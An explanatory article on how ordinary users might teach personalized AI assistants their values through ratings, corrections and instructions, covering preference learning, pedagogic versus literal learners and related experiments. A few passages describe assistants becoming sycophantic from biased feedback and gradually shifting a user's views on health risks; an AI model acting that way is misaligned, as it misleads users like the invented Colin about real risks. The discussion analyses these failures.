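# Can Ordinary Users Teach Personalized AI Models Their Values Through Ongoing Feedback?

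## What it means to teach a model your values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini adapt to individual users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes this personalization as an AI system adjusting its behavior to what it knows, or can infer, about one user. Much of what an assistant picks up is facts and style preferences, for example that a user lives in Leeds, writes Python and likes short answers. Two separate questions are whether a user with no technical training can also teach it values, using only ratings, corrections and conversation, and whether it still acts on those values months later. Here the user is the teacher, and the model or program that adapts is the learner.

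Colin, an invented user, is 54 and takes medication for high blood pressure. In January he asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant explains in its first paragraph that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure drugs, then adds three more paragraphs about his weight, his drinking and his duty to look after himself. Colin is glad to have the first paragraph and resents the rest. Over the next five months he tries to get the assistant to be candid about health risks without preaching at him.

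Colin is trying to teach a value, meaning a standard that a person would apply across many situations and stand by on reflection. His value applies to ibuprofen, wine, a skipped screening appointment and probably his brother's smoking. A taste concerns things like tone, length or format, such as Colin's general preference for short replies. One way to tell the two apart is to vary length and preaching independently. He would accept a long reply if the risk were complicated, but he would still object to a single sentence of preaching. The distinction is not always this clear, because another user might dislike only the tone of preaching, which would make the dislike a taste.

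### Six signals and two places to keep them

Colin has six ways to get his standard across. An assistant's developer can keep what he sends as text, which goes into the prompt when he next asks something, or can use it to train weights specific to him. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output.)

| Signal | Colin's version | Kept as text | Kept in weights |
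|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-down on the ibuprofen reply | A note that he disliked it | An example of a reply to make less likely |
| Choice between two replies | Picks the shorter answer about wine | A note, or a summary of many choices | A preferred reply paired with a rejected one |
| Edit | Deletes the last paragraph of a draft | The rule that the deletion suggests | The edited version paired with the original |
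| Correction in words | "Tell me the risk, skip the sermon" | The sentence itself | Replies from before and after the correction, as a pair |
| Standing instruction | "Be frank about health risks and leave the decision to me" | The sentence itself, in every prompt | Replies that follow the instruction, which someone must first produce |
| Silence | Reads the answer and closes the app | Usually nothing | At most, weak evidence that the reply was acceptable |

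The rating is the simplest form of evaluative feedback, which indicates how good an output was. Colin can give it with one click, but it leaves out his reason. The standing instruction includes the reason, but he has to know his own standard well enough to write it down. Silence is the most common signal for many users and the hardest to interpret, because a satisfied user and one who has given up may behave the same way.

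In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of personalized model for the same people. They started from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people had rated replies from language models. In one of their text versions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, condensed a participant's demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations into a short profile, which shows that ratings can be stored as text too. The profile went into the system prompt, the background instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

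The version with user-specific weights works differently. Training learns a bank of components, $V$, that all users share, and a small set of numbers, $w_i$, for each user $i$. Multiplying them gives that user's personal code:

$$e_i = V \cdot w_i$$

The code is a set of numbers that no person can read, and it fills ten positions in front of the prompt, where words would normally go. Training also changes the main model, which everyone shares, so "user-specific weights" means a small personal part attached to a much larger shared one. A user who is new to the system gets a generic code.

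Colin could open a text profile, find the line "dislikes health warnings" and fix it, which he couldn't do with the learned weights $w_i$. But a text profile holds only what a person or model has put into words, while learned weights can pick up a pattern in his choices that he has never noticed.

### What current assistants do with memory and ratings

Kirk and colleagues note that deployed systems typically personalize by adding information about the user to the system prompt. As of late 2026, the companies' own pages are consistent with this.

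According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories and custom instructions and, depending on plan and region, on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Where the memory summary is available, users can read it and type corrections into it. But the summary may omit details, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may not include every factor behind it. Colin can correct what he sees, but he can't confirm that nothing else influences ChatGPT's replies. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a piece of information less often, but leaves the original source in place.

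Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation, and that users can open, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude does not store topics about health, religious beliefs, politics and similar matters. Colin would have to switch on a setting for sensitive topics, which does not apply to earlier chats. Claude does remember communication preferences, so it might well store "don't preach" but not his blood pressure. The default has an evident privacy rationale, but it also excludes many of the subjects on which people hold values.

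By contrast, Google's Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize replies when memory is on, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Eligible users can view and edit a memory summary, and Gemini keeps their standing instructions until they delete them. Microsoft says the memories Copilot saves are part of the context it uses to generate responses.

Companies mostly handle ratings separately from personalization. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT allows the company to train its models on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI does not list ratings among its sources for memory. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* is more explicit about the separation. The company stores the rated conversation for up to five years, removes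 the link to the user's ID before using it, may train models on it, and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. Google also disconnects reviewed feedback from the account and keeps it for up to three years. But the separation is less clear at Google, because the activity that Gemini saves to an account also includes feedback, and Google uses that activity for personalization in some regions and settings.

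So when Colin clicks thumbs-down in January, his click may be one of millions that shape how a future model treats everyone, though he probably believes he is teaching his own assistant. The documented way to do that is to tell the assistant what he wants in words. This also means that, for the big assistants, user-specific weights are mainly a research method at present. At least one startup, First Person Labs, wants to go further than memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that the company thinks models can become more personalized than today's note-taking allows.

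### One signal, several meanings

Suppose Colin's thumbs-down does reach a learner dedicated to him. It could mean "too long", "do not moralize", or even "stop telling me about risks", which is close to the opposite of what he wants. A learner that interprets it as "too long" may shorten the next reply by cutting the warning and keeping the advice about his weight.

Preference learning makes the problem precise. The term covers methods that fit a model to a person's choices or ratings so that it predicts what they will prefer. The standard starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a score, $s$, and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

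$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a short, frank reply scores 2 for Colin and a long, preachy one scores 1, the difference is 1, and he picks the short one with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every reply's score wouldn't change the predictions.

Kirk and colleagues used a method of the same form to train user-specific weights. Each training example pairs a reply the participant preferred with one they did not, and training increases the logistic function of the difference between the two replies' scores. A reply's score depends on how much more probable it is under the personalized model than under the original model.

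Two explanations could account for Colin's choice. Either a reply loses a point for being long, or it loses a point for moralizing. The rejected reply was both long and moralizing, so each explanation gives his choice a 73% probability, and repeating the comparison a hundred times wouldn't separate them. He needs to compare a long reply that is frank throughout with a short one that moralizes. Under the length explanation, he has a 27% chance of picking the long reply. Under the moralizing explanation, he has a 73% chance. Each time he picks the long reply, the odds shift towards the moralizing explanation by a factor of about 2.7. If the two explanations started out equally likely, three such picks in a row would make the moralizing explanation about 20 times as likely as the length explanation.

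Ordinary use may rarely produce such a pair, because a sermon makes a response longer, and Colin does not know to ask for one. A single sentence from him ("length is fine, just don't lecture me") would teach the learner as much as several well-chosen comparisons, if the learner interprets it as he intends.

The formula also allows for Colin picking the worse reply now and then, more often when the scores are close, but it doesn't account for mistakes that always lean the same way. Suppose he tends to click thumbs-down on replies that frighten him, even accurate ones he is later grateful for. A learner that fits his clicks will record a preference for reassurance, and more clicks will make it more confident. This is one way a model can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else.

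### Three conditions for success

Colin's teaching works if his signals are informative, if the learner reads them correctly, and if the result stays right.

Feedback is informative about a user's values only if different values would have led to different feedback. Even a careful choice between two preachy replies fails this test, as does a click that follows the user's mood. Researchers might check ratings against what people say they value, which PRISM makes possible. Before rating anything, its participants described their guiding principles and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Where the ratings and descriptions disagree, it is not obvious which to trust, because people can describe themselves too kindly and can also click carelessly. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, users were more favorable to methods that ask about their preferences than to methods that infer them.

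A learner has to work out how widely a signal applies as well as what it means. When Colin says "skip the sermon" about ibuprofen, the learner might conclude that he wants no sermons about painkillers, about health, or about anything, including his pension. The narrowest reading would force him to repeat himself every week. Too broad a reading could do harm if the learner also stops giving warnings. Colin's sentence doesn't show which he meant, so the learner has to assume something about what people usually mean when they correct it.

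The last condition concerns drift, a gap that grows over time between what a personalized model does and what its user would endorse on reflection. Drift can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The model can drift away from a user's values even when the user hasn't changed. For example, a memory system might rewrite its summary of Colin every few weeks. Through a series of rewrites that each look reasonable, "wants frank risk information without moralizing" could become "prefers brief health answers", and by June the assistant might no longer mention that a new cold remedy could raise his blood pressure. OpenAI says that what ChatGPT derives from chat history can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember, so this kind of drift is possible, though the statement doesn't show that it happens. A company can also replace the underlying model, and the new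 one may follow the same note differently.

A user can change after teaching the model what he wants. In July Colin has a heart scare, and now he would welcome some nagging. But the assistant still does exactly what he taught it in May, which is to leave the decision to him. Its perfect memory is part of the problem. Colin could fix this by revising the instruction, or the assistant could ask whether he still means it.

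The model can also change the user. Suppose the assistant has mentioned risks more and more lightly since spring, and Colin has gradually come to feel that his blood pressure is not much to worry about. If asked in the autumn, he would say he is content, because his opinion has shifted to match the assistant's replies. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research on recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and shopping sites. That research raised the worry that such systems shape users' preferences and values instead of adapting to them.

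This last kind is the hardest to detect, because satisfaction ratings can rise while it happens. A change of mind isn't always a fault, since a person can learn something true from an assistant and revise a value for good reason. It is a fault if Colin would no longer endorse his new attitude once he knew how he had come by it, and a rating scale doesn't measure that. Researchers can at least test whether personalization caused a change by giving some people an assistant that keeps no information about them and comparing the groups, as Akbulut and colleagues did with 992 participants over five days.

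## Theory: how a learner should interpret examples chosen to teach it

When Colin deletes one moralizing sentence from a long draft and leaves the rest, a learner has to assume something about why he stopped there. A literal learner assumes he was just acting on his preferences and cut a sentence he disliked. A pedagogic learner assumes he chose the edit in order to teach, so it also infers that the length and the warning are fine and that the deleted sentence was the only problem. The pedagogic learner gets more out of the same edit, but the extra inferences are reliable only if Colin had the learner in mind, and he may have stopped because he was interrupted.

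Cognitive scientists and roboticists worked out most of the theory on toy problems about rectangles, lawns and soup. The theory is relevant to values because a learner can't observe them and, as with the objectives in those problems, has to infer them from what a person does.

### Teaching and learning as two linked equations

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put the idea into two equations. The teacher knows the right concept, $h$, and picks some data, $d$, to show the learner:

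$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The more an example would raise the learner's belief in the right concept, the more likely the teacher is to pick it. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly this holds. At 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher picks only the most helpful ones. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, and takes the teacher's way of choosing into account:

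$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the learner's belief before seeing the example, and the sum runs over all the concepts it considers possible.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses even numbers to illustrate how a teacher should choose examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct examples, and a random draw from a finite list, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw the first set would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A good example has to fit the concept and also rule out other concepts the learner might infer.

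The two equations depend on each other, since the teacher's choice uses the learner's beliefs and the learner's beliefs use the teacher's choice. One way to solve them is to start with a person who isn't teaching at all and then update each side in turn until the numbers settle. A small example from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, is simple enough to do by hand. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it learns by watching one person walk past. Suppose it starts with even odds. A person who is just walking uses the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. If the robot sees her on the pavement, it calculates:

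$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac12}{\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

If it sees her on the grass, the probability is 1.

Now suppose she wants to teach this robot, with $\alpha = 1$. If grass is allowed, walking on it would lead the robot to give the truth a probability of 1, while walking on the pavement would lead it to give only 1/3. She therefore picks grass three times as often as pavement, or 75% of the time. A robot that expects this will lower its probability for "allowed" to 1/5 when it sees her on the pavement. Repeating this reasoning gives 1/7, then 1/9, approaching 0. In the limit, she always walks on the grass when it is allowed, as the pedagogic person in Milli and Dragan's example does, so a robot that sees her on the pavement can conclude that grass is forbidden. With a very large $\alpha$, one round is enough. After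 seeing her on the pavement, the literal learner gives "grass allowed" a probability of 1/3, and the pedagogic learner gives it 0.

The equations can have more than one solution. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object is the natural convention, but pressing blue for the red one would work equally well if the person and the robot both expected it. Shafto and colleagues get a single solution by fixing the starting point, usually a person who picks examples at random. An assistant has no guarantee that its starting point matches the user's. One user may give a thumbs-down for factual errors and another for anything irritating, and either convention would work if the assistant shared it.

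Human learners seem to reason roughly as the second equation describes. In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 84 people each saw three examples of a made-up object, a box with a line inside it, and rated how likely various other boxes were to be the same kind of object. Each person was truthfully told either that a teacher had specially selected the examples or that they were a random sample. People who thought a teacher had selected the examples generalized less widely, since a teacher would presumably have shown them the extremes.

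Another experiment in the same paper suggests that reading examples this way is less automatic. Students guessed the position of a hidden rectangle from two labeled points. When a teacher had supposedly chosen two points inside the rectangle, students drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. When one point was inside and one outside, only students who had first acted as the teacher put the inside point near a corner, so some practice at teaching may help people recognize when examples were chosen to teach them.

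### Learning while helping

An assistant has to answer Colin's questions while it is still learning what he wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to do that learning. A program watches behavior and infers the reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended this method to a game between a human and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

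The game has a set of possible situations, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how actions change the situation. It also has a set of possible objectives, $\theta$, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the true objective, but only the human knows it. The robot therefore has a reason to learn from the human's actions, and the human has a reason to make them informative, because a better-informed robot is more useful.

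Perfectly rational players who could agree on their strategies beforehand would have an optimal way to play. People are not perfectly rational, and they rarely agree on a strategy with their software. Fisac and colleagues therefore assumed a human who usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)}$$

In this formula $s$ is the situation, $b$ is the robot's current belief about the objective, and $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the two players' actions. $Q$ is the best result that the pair can expect from there. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. After each human action, the robot updates its belief:

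$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The human teaches because $Q$ depends on the robot's belief $b$, so an action that corrects that belief improves the expected result. The robot is a pedagogic learner because it interprets her actions with the same formula. Unlike the teacher in Shafto's classroom, the human wants dinner and teaches only as far as that helps her get it. This suits everyday use, where a user like Colin mostly wants to know about his knee.

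Fisac and colleagues tried this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot still fails to work out the recipe. A pedagogic robot sees the same actions but reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it switches to soup.

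With four possible recipes and a human who made few mistakes ($\beta = 5$), the pedagogic version of the game produced the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the human made more mistakes ($\beta = 1$), the rates fell to 29% and 24%, respectively.

These figures come from a simulation with no human participants, and the simulated human followed the exact formula that the pedagogic robot assumed. The comparison also changed two things at once. In the 97% condition the human took the robot's beliefs into account, and in the 46% condition she ignored them. So the experiment shows how much a pair can gain when the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. It doesn't show what happens when the robot expects teaching but the human is just doing the task.

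### When the learner is wrong about the person

We can quantify that mismatch in the lawn example by scoring a learner on its squared error, the squared difference between the probability it assigns to "grass allowed" and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if forbidden). Grass is allowed half the time.

| Person | Learner | Error if allowed | Error if forbidden | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
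| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 1/9 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The worst case pairs a literal person with a pedagogic learner. If grass is allowed, she still happens to take the pavement half the time, and each time the learner becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A literal learner makes a milder mistake with a person who teaches. When she stays on the pavement to show that grass is forbidden, the learner misses the signal and still assigns a 1/3 chance to grass being allowed.

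If they had to answer yes or no after seeing "pavement", both learners would answer "forbidden" and be right equally often. The harm comes from overconfidence, because an assistant that is certain has no reason to ask Colin what he meant. It would have a reason to ask if it gave the alternative a 1/3 chance.

Milli and Dragan proved that this ranking holds in every game in which the person and the learner share the same payoff. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and the pedagogic person, $L_0$ and $L_1$ for the two learners, and $U$ for the payoff. The definitions do most of the work. Each learner is the best possible response to the person it assumes, and the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal learner as the literal person does. The proof takes three lines:

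1. $U(H_1, L_1) \ge U(H_1, L_0)$, because $L_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1, L_0) \ge U(H_0, L_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with $L_0$.
3. $U(H_0, L_0) \ge U(H_0, L_1)$, because $L_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

A literal learner with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic learner with a literal person. The proof doesn't require people to teach optimally, only that their attempts at teaching leave the literal learner no worse off.

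Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal learner may be the safer choice. The theorem gives that advice less support than it first seems to, because the two mismatched pairs it compares differ in both the person and the learner, and a developer can choose only the learner. The theorem's first line favors a pedagogic learner when the person is pedagogic, and its third line favors a literal learner when the person is literal. The ranking doesn't show which advantage is larger, so the choice depends on the size of each advantage and on how many users teach.

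In the lawn example, the pedagogic learner's expected error is 0.056 lower than the literal learner's when the person teaches and 0.083 higher when the person doesn't. It therefore has the lower error on average if more than 60% of people teach. At 70%, its expected error is 0.075, against 0.089 for the literal learner. A third learner, given the 70% figure, would assign "allowed" a probability of 13% after "pavement", and its expected error would be lower than both, at 0.065. So it matters what share of real people teach, and whether they teach in the way the models assume.

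### A test on real demonstrations

The demonstrations for the test came from Ho and colleagues, who recruited 60 people online and dropped two because of missing data. Participants moved across a grid towards a goal worth points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, giving eight possible sets of rules. All of them knew the rules. One group played for a bonus. The other group also learned that another person would watch their route and use what they learned on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to their own bonus.

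People in the second group took detours over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe. Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that nobody is teaching. The program recovered the true rules better from the second group, who were trying to teach them. This matches the second line of the proof, in which a literal learner also benefits when a person tries to teach.

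Milli and Dragan ran a literal and a pedagogic learner on the same routes. The literal learner assumed that people mostly take efficient paths. The pedagogic learner assumed that people balance earning points against teaching, and it measured teaching by how much each step raised a literal learner's belief in the true rules. They took the models' settings from a 2018 follow-up by Ho's group, which had found that these settings matched human routes best. Each learner chose the set of rules to which it gave the highest probability, and its score was how often that choice was right.

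The pedagogic learner did worst of all with people who were just playing, as the theory predicts. With people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did at least as well as the pedagogic one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that the literal learner is better with teachers. But the pedagogic learner did not show the advantage that the first line of the proof predicts, even under conditions that should have favored it. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic learner did better than the literal one, so the problem was the mismatch between the model and how real people behaved.

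Part of that gap exists because people differ. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were just playing, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people who were asked to teach, even though everyone in that group had the same instructions and the same financial reason to teach. Users of an assistant have no such instructions or financial reason, so the share who teach in everyday use could well be lower.

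This mixture explains only some of the result. In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed, and the pedagogic learner's fell to 90% but was still higher. Real teachers must therefore also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify, and which reduced the literal learner's accuracy less.

### Why a better model of people can be worse at reading them

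Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate model of people, a blend in which a person picks each step from either the literal or the pedagogic model. An even blend predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone, but the learner that used it was no better at working out the rules.

Predicting a person's actions from a known goal is a different task from inferring the goal from their actions. Milli and Dragan use a tiny data set and two tables of probabilities to show that a model can be better at one and worse at the other. The labels below come from Colin's case, not the paper. Some users want shorter replies and others want no moralizing, and each user sends one of three signals.

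| What the user wants | Signal | Times in the data | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | Asks for a summary | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shorter replies | Thumbs-down | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No moralizing | Thumbs-down | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No moralizing | Types "don't lecture me" | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models give every other combination a probability of zero. A model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine signals. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and Model 2 scores (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model 1's score is four times as high because it correctly predicts that users who hate moralizing will say so in words.

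To score how well each model infers a user's wish from a signal, we start from even odds between the two wishes, apply Bayes' rule to each signal, and multiply the probabilities given to what the user really wanted. A request for a summary or a typed "don't lecture me" reveals the wish with certainty under both models, so only the three thumbs-downs affect the comparison. Under Model 1, a thumbs-down is equally likely from both kinds of user, so each wish gets a probability of 1/2 and the score is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under Model 2, a thumbs-down means "no moralizing" with probability 2/3. Two of the three thumbs-downs came from users who wanted that, so the score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inferring what users want, even though it is worse at predicting their signals.

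The result in this example depends on the learner starting with the wrong odds. It starts with even odds, but six of the nine signals come from users who dislike moralizing, and Model 2's error happens to cancel that mistake. With the correct odds of two to one, Model 1 would also score 0.148 and Model 2 would drop to 0.128. A learner with the right starting odds and a perfect model of people could expect to do at least as well as any other. But no model of people is perfect, and the better predictor of two flawed models can still be worse at inference, because its advantage may come from predicting details that have nothing to do with what the person wants.

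An assistant that learns from clicks could become very good at predicting Colin's ratings by learning that he rates mostly in the evening and gets harsher when he is tired. That would not help it tell whether he disliked a response because it was too long or because it moralized. So accuracy at predicting a user's next rating, a natural way to test a personalized model, is only indirect evidence that the model has found the user's values.

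### The case for pedagogic learners

Supporters of pedagogic learners can accept the theorem and still object to using a literal learner as the remedy. A literal learner ignores the information a careful teacher conveys by choosing one example over another, and that loss matters most when examples are few. An assistant usually has few examples, since Colin will not correct it five hundred times.

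*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested this with simulated robot arms that stack blocks. Suppose a teacher wants the blue block next to the green one, and a red block is already beside the green. Moving the blue block to the green one leaves it unclear which neighbor matters, but the teacher can make the goal clear by moving the green block to the blue one instead, away from the red. When teachers were trained to avoid such ambiguity and learners were trained to recognize goals from behavior, the learners learned faster than those in ordinary pairs, especially with few demonstrations.

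Both the teacher and the learner in that experiment were programs, and both had practiced recognizing a goal from their own movements. As in ChefWorld, the learner was built for the kind of teacher it got. The result supports the claim that pedagogic learning is useful when the person teaches the way the learner assumes, but it doesn't resolve Milli and Dragan's objection that real people often don't.

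A better answer is to let the learner judge when somebody is teaching. The Milli and Dragan test used one task and one model of human teachers, with settings fixed in advance, so it is stronger evidence against that model than against the whole approach. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review of this research for engineers, points out that communication isn't always purely helpful, so models of it need to allow for other motives. It also notes that people usually establish that they are communicating before they communicate, for instance by catching someone's eye.

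An assistant could use cues of that kind. "From now on, tell me the risk and skip the sermon" is clearly a lesson, and so is an entry Colin types into his memory settings. When he deletes a paragraph from a draft he is about to send to his brother, he is probably just editing. A learner could interpret the first two pedagogically and the third literally, and treat a thumbs-down as something in between. The 13% learner in the lawn example did this crudely, by using the share of people who teach. But the cues have to be reliable, and Milli and Dragan's teachers varied a good deal even when everyone knew the task was to teach.

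### Can language models tell when someone is teaching?

The robots in these studies used explicit probabilities that a researcher could set to "literal" or "pedagogic". A language model has no such setting, and how it interprets a correction depends on its training and prompt, so researchers have to test it. Recent studies have tested parts of a language model's ability to interpret examples chosen to teach it.

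Part of interpreting examples is considering how they were selected. If a hidden rule produces 2, 16 and 4, people tend to guess "powers of two" rather than "even numbers", because three powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule allowed any even number. Between 1 and 100 there are 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. If the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule, one example favors the narrower rule by a factor of about 7, and three favor it by a factor of about 360. The learner only has to assume that the examples came from the rule, which takes less insight than recognizing that a teacher chose them.

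Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave such problems, using numbers and cities, to five models, including GPT-4o and several small open models. When they asked only whether another item would fit, they found no strong evidence that the models noticed the coincidence. The models began to show sensitivity to it when the prompt listed each item's properties, such as "even" or "a power of 2". GPT-4o then came close to human judgments in the number game. For Colin, this suggests that a model may do better if the possible meanings of his signal (too long, too preachy, too frightening) are spelled out first. But all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may not need this help.

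A learner also has to tell a deliberate message from something a person let slip. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate a quantity and then see another player's number. The number was either advice or the player's real answer, which the model had "spied". Both models moved their estimates less towards advice than towards the spied answer, as people do, and they adjusted more when the players had a reason to cooperate.

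The models were much less reliable outside the laboratory setting. When Wu and colleagues asked them to judge products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, their judgments had correlations below 0.2 with those of a rational model of how far to trust the speaker. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved this considerably. The study is about distrust, where a deliberate message should count for less, whereas a pedagogic learner should infer more from a helpful user's deliberate message. Both inferences depend on first recognizing that the message was deliberate, and the many irrelevant details in real conversations can distract from this.

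Language models can also reason about a learner when they teach. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the route that a simulated student took through a network of points with rewards. The student did not know all the connections, and the model could reveal one. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that works out which connections the student is missing and reveals the most useful one. Human scores on the same task fell into two clusters, which fits a mixture of people who think about the student and people who follow a rule of thumb, such as pointing to the biggest reward. This is more evidence that a learner should expect a mix of teachers.

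Harootonian and colleagues then added a step that had improved human teaching. Before choosing a connection to teach, the models had to mark three that the student probably didn't know. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, and some models got worse. An assistant might likewise explain well what Colin was trying to teach it but fail to use that explanation in its next reply.

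None of these studies tests whether a model treats a user's correction as a lesson. Shafto's experiment with the boxes suggests a way to test this. Researchers could give a model the same edited draft twice, saying once that the user made the edits to teach the assistant and once that the user was tidying an email. They could then measure how much the model's two next drafts differ, and compare both with what the user says they wanted.

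### What silence means to each learner

The literal and pedagogic readings differ most when a person leaves something out, because a pedagogic learner draws conclusions from the omission. The ChefWorld robot learned about soup from a turn in which the human only waited. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a learner that works in a similar way. Its tutor picks balls from a bucket of mostly purple ones. If the tutor keeps avoiding purple, the learner concludes that purple balls don't help to reach the goal.

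To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Colin receives a preachy reply about wine and sends no feedback. The learner starts with even odds that he is content with such replies or objects to them, and it assumes that a contented user never complains. A literal learner might assume that a user who objects says so only 10% of the time, since people complain when they feel like it. After one silence, it puts the chance that Colin is content at 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. A pedagogic learner assumes that a user who objects corrects it 90% of the time, because he wants it to learn, so it puts the chance at 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. After three silences, the literal learner's estimate is 58% and the pedagogic learner's is 99.9%.

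If Colin really does correct every reply that annoys him, the pedagogic learner has worked out his preferences quickly and without bothering him. If he has given up correcting it, the learner has wrongly inferred, with near certainty, that he likes being lectured. It could guard against this mistake by first checking how often he comments on anything, or by asking him once. Under these assumptions, a single complaint would also correct the mistake, but a user who has given up is unlikely to make one.

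## Experiments on how nonexperts choose examples

Milli and Dragan found that people who were trying to teach departed from the standard model of a teacher, but they did not identify how. Experiments in which people pick examples for a robot or a program show some of these departures. Most of these experiments date from 2010 to 2021 and used learners much simpler than today's assistants, but they are still evidence about people.

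### How few examples a perfect teacher needs

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, asked 481 people online to teach a robot assistant which car prices are acceptable. In one version, prices are whole numbers from 10,000 to 30,000, and anything up to 19,000 is acceptable. A perfect teacher needs two examples, 19,000 labeled acceptable and 19,001 labeled unacceptable, because only one cutoff fits both.

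A learner that picks its own questions would start in the middle, at 20,000, and each answer would halve the range of possible cutoffs. There are 20,002 possible cutoffs, including "accept everything" and "accept nothing", so it may need 15 questions. A learner that sees random prices can't be certain of the cutoff until it has seen both 19,000 and 19,001, which takes about 30,000 draws on average.

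An approximate answer takes fewer examples or questions. Suppose the learner places its cutoff midway between the closest acceptable and unacceptable prices it has seen. It needs about 50 random examples or 6 questions of its own to misjudge only 1% of prices, and about 500 random examples or 9 questions to misjudge only 0.1%. According to *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ random examples and to $1/2^n$ with $n$ questions, while a perfect teacher needs only two examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) stresses that the number stays at two however small the permitted error is.

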